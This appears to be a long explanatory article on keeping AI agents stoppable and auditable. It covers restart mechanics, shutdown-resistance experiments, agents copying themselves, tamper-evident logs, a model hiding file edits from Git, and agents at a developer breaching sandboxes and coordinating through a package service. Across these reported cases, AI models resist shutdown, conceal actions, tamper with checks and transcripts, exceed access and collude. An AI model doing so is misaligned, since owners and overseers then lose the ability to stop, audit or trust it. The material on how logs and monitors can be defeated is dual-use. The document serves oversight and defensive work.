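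Trained habits can also produce the acts that the theory warns about. If changing a test earned a model rewards during training, it may change tests later without any long-term plan. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a version that stopped recording the markers its checker relied on. According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed the settings of their own evaluation in July 2026. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These cases don't show that the models were maximising a utility function, but an owner would face the same broken check or missing record either way. Such habits need not be common. InfraBench's reviewers flagged only a tiny share of commands as attempts to find or use the grading system.

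An agent can become hard to correct even if it has no tendency to resist correction. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe a learner that takes in both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself to give the corrections less and less weight while its task performance stays high. They show this pattern in a small simulation but have not tested it in deployed systems. A server agent with fixed weights could do something similar by dropping the file of its owner's corrections from its prompt to save time.

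For language models, the theorems are most useful for exposing bad arguments for trusting an agent. Evidence that an agent keeps its goal is not evidence that it will leave the health check alone, and a small error today can grow if the agent keeps choosing its own successor. The theorems don't give the probability of these failures, which depends on the model and its training. But the shop's owner can run the health check from another machine without knowing that probability.

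## Restarts, scheduled jobs and staying in operation

An owner who finds a falsified health check may decide to stop the agent. On a host the agent administers, this takes more than closing a program, because the mechanisms that restart the agent after an update or a crash can also restart it after the owner stops it. In experiments, some models have also interfered with their own shutdown, and researchers have argued about why.

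### How an agent restarts itself

When an owner asks an OpenClaw agent to install the latest version of OpenClaw, the agent has to replace the program that runs its own tool calls, so it can't supervise the whole job. It can call the Gateway's update command, described in OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, and attach a message to itself for later, such as "check the new version, then finish tonight's backup."

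The updater first checks that the new version is compatible with the machine. If it isn't, the update halts and the old command-line tool still works, according to OpenClaw. The Gateway merges restart requests that arrive together and waits at least 30 seconds between restarts. During a restart, its process ends and the agent briefly consists only of files on a disk. The model is still running on the provider's computers, but nothing sends it this agent's prompts.

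The service manager starts the new version, which reads the settings file and checks that all settings have permitted names and values. If they all do, the Gateway starts and saves a copy of the file as the last known good configuration. It then gives the session one more turn, with the attached message as the prompt. The model has no memory of the restart, so it can continue the job only from what the harness saved. The agent can also read a stored record of the update to confirm which version is running.

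An agent can cause a restart without requesting one. For example, changing the Gateway's network port makes the Gateway restart automatically by default.

### Where a restart fails

A bad edit to the settings file can go unnoticed for days and then keep the agent from starting. A running Gateway ignores an invalid file, but one that is starting has no earlier settings in memory, so it fails to start. If the agent misspells a setting on Monday, the owner may notice nothing until Thursday, when an update restarts the Gateway and the agent stops responding.

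An agent with a shell can edit OpenClaw's configuration file directly, bypassing OpenClaw's own tools, which would reject a misspelling before saving it. If a misspelling leaves the Gateway down, the last known good copy of the file is still on the disk, but only a repair command restores it, according to OpenClaw's configuration guide. The command works while the Gateway is down, but the agent can't run it then because its tool calls go through the Gateway. Someone has to log in to the host, which is awkward for an owner who normally reaches the server by messaging the agent.

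Restarts can also repeat endlessly. The service manager may keep starting a Gateway that fails each time on the same invalid file. An agent can also create a loop if its follow-up message contains an instruction to restart whenever a fault persists, and restarting doesn't fix the fault. The 30-second wait would still allow up to 2,880 restarts a day.

If the Gateway can't prepare for a restart, the restart stays pending and the Gateway doesn't try again by itself. An agent that doesn't check whether the restart happened may then report that an update has taken effect when it hasn't.

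A small program outside the Gateway can handle most of these failures. If the Gateway doesn't respond within ten minutes of a restart, the program could run the repair command once and alert the owner. It should not keep retrying the repair, or it will create another loop.

### Why stopping the process may not stop the work

If the owner kills the Gateway process from a terminal, the service manager may treat this as a crash and restart it. The owner set up the service manager to do this, so the restart is not the agent resisting. Logging out may not stop the process either, because OpenClaw advises Linux users to keep the service running after logout. Disabling the web dashboard does not stop current runs.

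OpenClaw's stop command can fail if a host has two versions installed. According to OpenClaw's *Updates and rollbacks*, the older version will not stop the service if the newer one last saved the settings.

Stopping the Gateway pauses OpenClaw's scheduled jobs, but a job in the operating system's scheduler can run without the Gateway and could start it again. Background scripts like the two that Ash left running need neither the Gateway nor the model.

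Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law deals with halting dangerous systems, points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Stopping it in one place may also leave it active in another. A complete stop therefore has to reach several things:

| What can continue | Why it continues | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The current run | Closing the chat or dashboard does not cancel it | Cancel the run or stop the Gateway |
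| The Gateway | The service manager restarts it | Disable the service, then stop the process |
| OpenClaw's scheduled jobs | The database keeps them until the Gateway returns | Disable them before any restart |
| Operating system jobs and background scripts | They run without the Gateway | Remove the jobs and end the processes under every account the agent could use |
| Copies and cloud workers | They run on other machines | Shut them down through the cloud account |
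| Access to outside services | Copied keys still work | Revoke the keys at each service |
| Requests already sent | Other people or programs act on them | Cancel them with the recipients |

Switching off the host stops everything in the first four rows until the host next boots. Using another machine to revoke the keys is also a good early step, because it limits what copies the owner hasn't found can do, but it won't stop a script that is deleting local files.

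In an emergency, an agent's owner should shut everything down at once. At other times, an abrupt stop can cause damage, for example by leaving a database half converted to a new format. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set order because heat and pressure remain inside. The owner can likewise let the conversion finish, or reverse it, before stopping the process.

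Perez also argues that stopping an agent must depend on controls that the agent can't alter or get around. Cutting off the harness's access to accounts and networks works whatever the model writes, but the agent may not comply with a request to stop.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let a computer shut down while they were working on it (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*). Each model had to solve simple mathematics problems, and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that the machine would shut down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model disabled the shutdown script or otherwise prevented it from working.

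In the first test, the prompt did not tell the models how to respond to a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter. The researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Gemini and Claude now complied every time, but three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs. In a later version, codex-mini did so 47% of the time, although the prompt told it to allow shutdown even if the task was incomplete. (The researchers had changed the set-up in the meantime, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier 30.)

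Models also resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's part of the prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to put ahead of the user's. They resisted more, too, when they were warned that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again if it was shut down. When asked to explain themselves, models often said they had wanted to finish the task, but some falsely said they had followed instructions.

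Schlatter and colleagues later extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives results for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All three resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without any instruction about it. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Perez cites a higher maximum of 97% despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. That figure probably comes from tests with the instruction in the developer's part of the prompt.

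Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. They come from one harmless task, and one model accounts for most of the resistance that remained after an instruction. The objection is fair, but it is less reassuring for an owner who hasn't written such an instruction.

### Ambiguous instructions or a wish to survive?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs per condition. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model that tried to submit its answers early would fail without having sabotaged anything.

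| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown given priority over all else, with a clear statement of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The DeepMind team concluded that the resistance came from a conflict between two instructions and was little evidence of a wish to survive. They described the danger as more one of accidents than of misalignment. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was told to allow shutdown but did not comply at once, its written reasoning included a question about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

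The team did not claim that its wording would always work. It tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own prompts.

Palisade's researchers replied that they too thought the models were mainly trying to finish the task, though their report had raised a survival drive as one possible explanation. They added that even the strongest wording had not stopped the behaviour in every model. They also argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and that this doesn't explain when the behaviour will occur.

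Several tests support the explanation that both teams favour. A commenter on Palisade's report rewrote the prompt so that the model earned points for finishing the task until a shutdown notice arrived, and for shutting down after that. Resistance fell to at most one run in 100 for o3, o4-mini and codex-mini, and stayed at two or fewer when the prompt included a warning like Palisade's about never running again. In December 2025 a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with DeepMind's.

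There is still disagreement about what the explanation means for safety. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one critic argued that a model that prevents shutdown to finish a task is doing what theorists had long predicted, since a model can reach almost any goal more easily while it is running. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model brings to every situation, because developers can override a prompted goal with a clear instruction. The critic's point matters in practice for a maintenance agent, which always has an unfinished task and whose owner may not have written any instruction about shutdown.

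One result doesn't fit the explanation well. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down, according to Fortune (2026). All seven acted to protect the other model, even though this went against their own task. Their methods included deception and disabling the shutdown. This result needs follow-up tests with clearer instructions, like those that changed how Palisade's result was understood.

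### Stop requests that an agent can check

An agent may also doubt that a stop request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a stop request at various points in recorded sessions of software work and recorded each model's response. Before deciding, the agent could ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. The study ran 63,000 such tests on seven current models.

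Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug reports, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions from real developers. On the developers' sessions, four of the seven models complied every time. Most of the failures came from the other three: Qwen 3.8 27B, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version with no signature check. They also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read, where the right response was to carry on. For the command-line tasks, the results were:

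| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

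Fable 5's results suggest that much of its apparent resistance was caution about who had sent the request. That caution is useful, because an outsider who can stop a maintenance agent can also stop the backups. A signature check would have helped Ash, which obeyed a stranger posing as its owner.

In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, asked to postpone a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Some of these failures may be clerical errors, since in 18.5% of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

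Without the signature check, 77% of the failures on the bug reports and command-line tasks were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An owner who watches only for refusals would miss them.

The tests measured an agent's immediate response to a request. The harness blocked further commands, so the agent could not disable a shutdown mechanism. It also could not prevent a request from being sent, for example by hiding a fault from the owner.

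### Agents whose service kept shrinking

An agent's task can also be to keep itself running. In a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues placed agents in a Kubernetes cluster and put each in charge of the service it was part of. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies to free up resources. The researchers warned each agent of this in its instructions and told it to keep the service continuously available.

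Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new copy in some runs, and six did so in every run. But the automatic process also removed copies added to the original deployment, a group of copies that Kubernetes manages together. To succeed, an agent had to create a separate deployment that the process did not touch. Only seven variants managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of its runs. Qwen 2.5 72B added copies in 80% of its runs but never created a separate deployment.

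Liu and colleagues describe the successful runs as escapes from a threat of termination. The design doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive, because the task called for more copies. The instructions did not mention copying, but they made availability the agent's main mission, and the researchers scored a separate deployment as completing the task. Kubernetes replaces missing copies by a fixed rule, and nobody takes this as a sign of self-preservation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

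The excess copying is better evidence of a problem. Eleven variants sometimes exceeded three copies, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of its runs. One agent had already created a working separate deployment, but created another when it saw that the original was still shrinking. This looks like the same failure to recognise a finished job that affects repair agents, and the extra copies could use up resources that other services need.

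The instructions also never told the agents to respect the reductions. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory is more directly relevant to resistance, because some models resumed copying when threatened with shutdown, even though the researchers had prohibited it.

### Telling a reliable service from a resistant agent

An agent that writes a startup script after a crash is doing maintenance, but the same script could be resistance if the agent wrote it after its owner ordered it to stop. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know who ordered the stop, whether the order reached the agent, and whether the agent wrote the script before or after the order. The service manager's records can show whether the agent or an automatic rule restarted the Gateway.

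It also matters whether the agent did more than its task required. A second copy of a web service may be a sensible precaution, but a copy on a machine that the owner didn't know about is harder to justify, especially if the agent left it out of its report. Even then, the agent may have made the copy because of an outsider's instruction in its memory.

Controlled tests can show more about why an agent resists shutdown because they change one condition at a time. If the agent stops resisting once its instructions give shutdown priority, or once its task is finished, the likely cause is a conflict between shutdown and the task. Such a conflict can't explain resistance that continues when no task is left and the shutdown order has been verified.

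*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model decide whether a new system should replace an old one, first as the old system and then as the new one. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a model counts as biased in this test if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. A real cost, such as an hour of downtime, would count equally in both roles.

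According to Perez, there are no figures for how often agents resist shutdown in real deployments. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted about 16% of the time, far less than in the most contrived experiments.

An owner can get some evidence about why an agent's activity continues after a stop by planning one on an ordinary day. After working through the table of things that can continue, the owner watches from another machine for new logins or model requests that use the agent's keys. Anything that reappears is most likely a forgotten timer. If the owner removes the timer, restarts the agent with a clear instruction not to recreate it, and finds it back at the next test, forgetfulness no longer explains its return.

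## Logs written by the party they record

When something restarts after an owner stops an agent, the owner checks the logs to find out why. On a host that the agent administers, the agent and its harness write many of those logs, and the agent can often edit the others. Routine upkeep can also remove entries as completely as deliberate tampering would. Cryptography can reveal later changes to an entry, but it can't show that the entry was true or that the log is complete. For that, the owner needs a second record that the agent and its harness don't control.

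### Four records of one deletion

Suppose an owner asks an agent to delete an old archive, february.tar, from a folder on the server. A nightly job updates a copy of that folder in cloud storage to match the original. The agent runs a command that deletes every file whose name begins with "feb". This removes february.tar, but also feb-invoices.tar, which the owner needed.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it later | Entry for the deletion |
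|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent, in its reply and memory files | The agent | "Deleted february.tar" |
| The harness's transcript | The harness | Any program under the harness's user account, including the agent's shell commands | The command, with no output |
| The operating system's log | The operating system | Any account with administrator rights | Two deleted files, if the owner had turned on this kind of logging |
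| The cloud service's record | The service | The service, and possibly an administrator of the owner's cloud account | Two removals, several hours later |

The agent's account is wrong because the agent reported, in good faith, what it had meant to delete. The transcript is accurate, but the command prints nothing when it succeeds, so a reader would need an earlier list of the folder's contents to work out which files matched.

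The operating system's log lists both files. But Linux systems usually don't record file deletions unless an administrator adds a rule, and the entry may identify only a user account that the agent shares with background scripts. The cloud service's record attributes the deletion to the nightly job. If that job had failed, the service would have no record of a deletion and would still hold both files. Ash's email reset left the same kind of gap, because the message stayed on the provider's server.

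OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger, which stores the time, the tool's name and the outcome of each action. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger never stores file names, commands or their output. An entry could show that a shell command succeeded at 10:20, but not what the command deleted.

Entries can be added to an append-only log but not changed or removed. Shapira and colleagues use the term for the daily notes of OpenClaw agents, but the agents can also rewrite these notes, so the term describes only how they normally use the files.

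Disagreement between records can expose a false claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log records delivery. But the server that issues approvals has a complete log with no approval for that email. The firm's policy requires an approval from that server, so this email disproves the statement. Zhao recommends settling in advance which records would decide such a question and who writes each of them.

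### How maintenance destroys evidence

A server that never discards its logs will eventually fill its disk, so administrators routinely manage logs. One common method is rotation, in which a program starts a new log file when the current one reaches a set size and discards the oldest. OpenClaw's *Configuration* gives a default limit of 100 MB per file, with up to five older files kept. If a fault produces the same error thousands of times a minute, the repeated entries can fill all six files and replace those from just before the fault began, which are the most likely to explain it.

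Programs also delete logs by age. OpenClaw removes its dated log files after 24 hours, so an owner who investigates Friday's deletion on Monday may find that the relevant file is gone. An organisation with a legal duty to keep logs would need a longer period. The audit ledger keeps up to 100,000 entries for 30 days. Each tool call adds one entry when it starts and another when it finishes, so the ledger can't hold a full 30 days for an agent that makes more than about 1,700 calls a day.

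OpenClaw masks passwords and keys before it writes log lines and transcripts to disk, and owners can't switch this redaction off. This is sensible, because anyone who could read the logs might otherwise use the keys. But if an agent had two keys for the same service, the mask may hide which one it used. Owners can also supply their own patterns for text to mask, and a pattern that is too broad could hide file names.

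A better design removes the sensitive text but keeps a record that the action happened. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the details of each action in its log and erases them when their retention period ends. It keeps the rest of the entry, including whether the system allowed the action, and adds a new entry to record the erasure.

An agent can also leave a gap in the record by turning off logging. Suppose an agent with a full disk turns off OpenClaw's audit ledger at 10:00, deletes some archives at 10:20 and turns the ledger back on at 11:00. OpenClaw doesn't reconstruct earlier events, so the missing hour looks the same as an hour in which the agent did nothing. OpenClaw's developers keep the ledger on by default because a ledger that an owner turns on after an incident has no record of that incident.

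The Gateway's ordinary log may also keep some trace of the change. According to OpenClaw, when the Gateway accepts new settings, this log records whether they came through the Gateway or from a direct edit to the file. By default, though, it disappears after 24 hours.

Even when nobody switches the ledger off, it can lose entries because of a crash, a storage failure or a full queue. OpenClaw's developers warn that "absence of a row proves nothing." Zhao applies the same caution to an approval log that a firm lost while moving its storage. Losing the log is a failure of record-keeping, but it isn't evidence that nobody gave the approval.

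Which logs an agent deleted can help the owner tell maintenance from concealment. If the disk was nearly full and the agent deleted the oldest logs first, it was probably not trying to hide anything. If it deleted only the hour that contained a failed repair, the owner has reason to look further.

### Linking each entry to the one before

Many tamper-evident logs use a hash function, H, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two texts that give the same string. A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

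hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is entry i, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to work by Haber and Stornetta on proving when a document existed.

A toy hash chain shows how this works. Suppose each entry mᵢ is the number of files an agent deleted on night i, and its "hash" hᵢ is the remainder after dividing 10hᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ by 97, with h₀ = 1. (A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone can find two entries with the same toy hash.) The agent deleted 41 files on the second night, and someone later changes that entry to 4.

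| Night | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Hash recalculated from the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 74 | 4 | 37 |
| 3 | 5 | 66 | 5 | 84 |
| 4 | 1 | 79 | 1 | 65 |

If the forger changes only the entry, anyone checking the log will calculate 37 for the second night and find 74 in the file. If the forger also changes 74 to 37, the mismatch moves to the third night. If the forger replaces the hashes for all three nights, no mismatch remains, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 79, could detect the change. An agent with write access to the log could recalculate the whole chain almost instantly, so a chain stored only on the agent's host offers little protection against the agent.

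### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, made old entries harder to forge. The logging machine shares a secret key, a₁, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a message authentication code (MAC), which nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

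zᵢ = MAC(aᵢ, hᵢ)

aᵢ₊₁ = H(aᵢ)

An intruder who takes over the machine after the fourth night finds only a₅. To change the second night's entry, the intruder would need a₂, which nobody can calculate from a₅. The trusted computer can still calculate every key from a₁ and check every code.

The method protects only entries written before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey point out that after that, the intruder can write anything. Once the trusted computer checks the log, the method can reveal that entries are missing, but preventing their deletion requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

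An agent that administers its own host is a harder case than the one that logging schemes with erased keys were designed for. If the agent has had full control from the start, it could copy each key before the machine erases it. To prevent this, the keys would have to stay in a process that the agent can't inspect.

Schneier and Kelsey add that none of this is necessary if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer, because it can send each entry there immediately. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers has to be online to work, so many owners could use this simpler method.

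### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking a hash chain can mean reading the whole log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoided this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the four nights:

root = H( H(H(m₁) ‖ H(m₂)) ‖ H(H(m₃) ‖ H(m₄)) )

An auditor who has kept the root can check the second night's entry with two other values, H(m₁) and the combined hash for nights three and four. If the entry has been changed from 41 to 4, the root the auditor computes won't match the saved one. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to this proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a proof of about 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

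Their design can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it, and that a clean-up removed only the entries it was supposed to. That would suit an agent whose duties include deleting old logs. But auditors have to keep earlier roots and ask for the proofs regularly, or tampering can go unnoticed.

### What it costs to record an agent this way

Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents. *NovaFabric* signs and timestamps the record of a whole run, while *Right to History* (2026) records agents' operating-system-level actions in a Merkle tree. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. A model request usually takes far longer than recording its result.

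*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that its full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain text logging. Each event took 512 bytes, so 100,000 events would need about 51 MB. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, though the overhead was also small on five recorded runs of a real coding agent.

They also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. Grouping every 100 events into a Merkle tree caught all ten, because the system had already stored hashes for each group. An intruder who can delete both the end of the log and its stored hashes can still go unnoticed, unless someone holds a copy elsewhere.

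A forger can also produce two complete logs that contradict each other but both pass their own checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected this by publishing the root of each group on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain. They estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. An owner with a second computer they trust can store the roots there for almost nothing.

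### A valid log can still be false

These methods protect whatever the harness writes, true or false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness so that its log left out the model's reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can be misleading without any such interference. The coding harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made, either because it had sent several at once or because the harness had rejected an argument.

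Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

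Zhao proves that no method relying only on an agent's own log can confirm that the agent did nothing forbidden. An agent that performs two permitted actions and records both produces the same log as one that also performs a forbidden third action but doesn't record it. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they are the same in both cases too. Proving that an agent did something forbidden is easier, since it takes only one reliably recorded violation.

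### A second writer

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They built a separate ledger that recorded all traffic between harness and model, every process started, and every file changed. A program compared this ledger with the harness's record to find events missing from the record and text in the record that had no match in the ledger.

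In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The search for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, and the search for missing events found some of SWE-agent's dropped tool calls. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the team used.

The two parts of the ledger catch different problems. In one experiment, the harness reported a failing test as passing, both to the model and in the record. The model traffic contained the same false report, but the operating system had logged the test's failure code, which exposed the discrepancy in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the case of the deleted archives, the log of file changes would have included feb-invoices.tar.

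These results depend on the harness being unable to write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. An agent with administrator rights might do both if the ledger ran on its host, so the ledger should run on another machine. The model's provider may also keep records that can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly.

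Some gaps would remain. In Zhao's invented case, the mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would rule out the last possibility.

### Models that concealed their changes

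Developers have also documented models hiding what they did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an April 2026 report on the model's safety tests, describes an early version that found a way to edit files it had no permission to change. It then took steps to keep those edits out of the change history in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Git links versions by their hashes, but this protects only the edits it records.

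In another case, an early version of the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. Its written reasoning included the need to keep its final answer from being too accurate. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found active patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. This is much stronger evidence of misaligned behaviour than a missing log, which routine maintenance could explain.

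The newsletter kenhuangus reports that, during internal testing, early versions of the model took apparently forbidden actions and then tried to conceal them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. This figure covers only attempts that Anthropic detected, so it would not include any action that was completely concealed. In its risk report, Anthropic described the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk.

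For the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and said these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. It found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This rate and the earlier one measure different behaviour, so comparing them doesn't show whether concealment has become more or less common.

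An agent can damage a record without a long-term plan. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its detection markers while trying to improve its score. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tampered with transcripts during a much larger incident.

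## When agents changed their developer's infrastructure

Tampering with a transcript can do more harm inside an AI developer than on an owner's server, because the developer's machines also store model weights and run the training that shapes new models. They also run graders, programs that score a model's work in training and tests, and monitors, which check for misbehaviour. An agent that copied its model's weights to an outside machine could keep running there after its developer had shut it down. If an agent altered a grader, later models would learn from false scores, and if it disabled a monitor, the developer might not find out about its misbehaviour.

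### AI work on the machines that run AI

Developers have good reasons to let AI change this infrastructure. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models improve programs through the same kind of edit-and-test loop as the Darwin Gödel Machine. By then, Google had been using a short rule written by AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres for more than a year, and the rule had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%. Engineers supplied the tests and could read the scheduling rule before putting it to use.

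Models now do much more of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

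OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to search its research environments for security holes. These tools can check far more often than human testers could. But a model's report that it found no holes is weak evidence if the model has a reason to leave one open.

### A package service becomes a message board

OpenAI has a particular reason to look for such holes, because its agents repeatedly broke through the barriers around them between May and July 2026. The company describes the full sequence in a technical report and in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by an outside team (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety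 research group.

The agents were being trained or tested. Each had its own sandbox, and most were supposed to have no contact with each other. Many were also not allowed to use the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network and that all the sandboxes shared.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared password for installing packages. But by 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

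A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and brought it down, as many large attachments had done to the mail server in *Agents of Chaos*. Nothing suggests the outage was deliberate, and the agents themselves depended on the service.

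OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, removed the shared password and launched a rebuilt version on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Some of the new agents ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed.

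### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a piece of software, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

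The main new board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They handed out work, asked each other to hold off using shared systems, and gave others a chance to veto risky plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents often coordinated poorly, sometimes overwriting each other's work or ignoring requests to wait.

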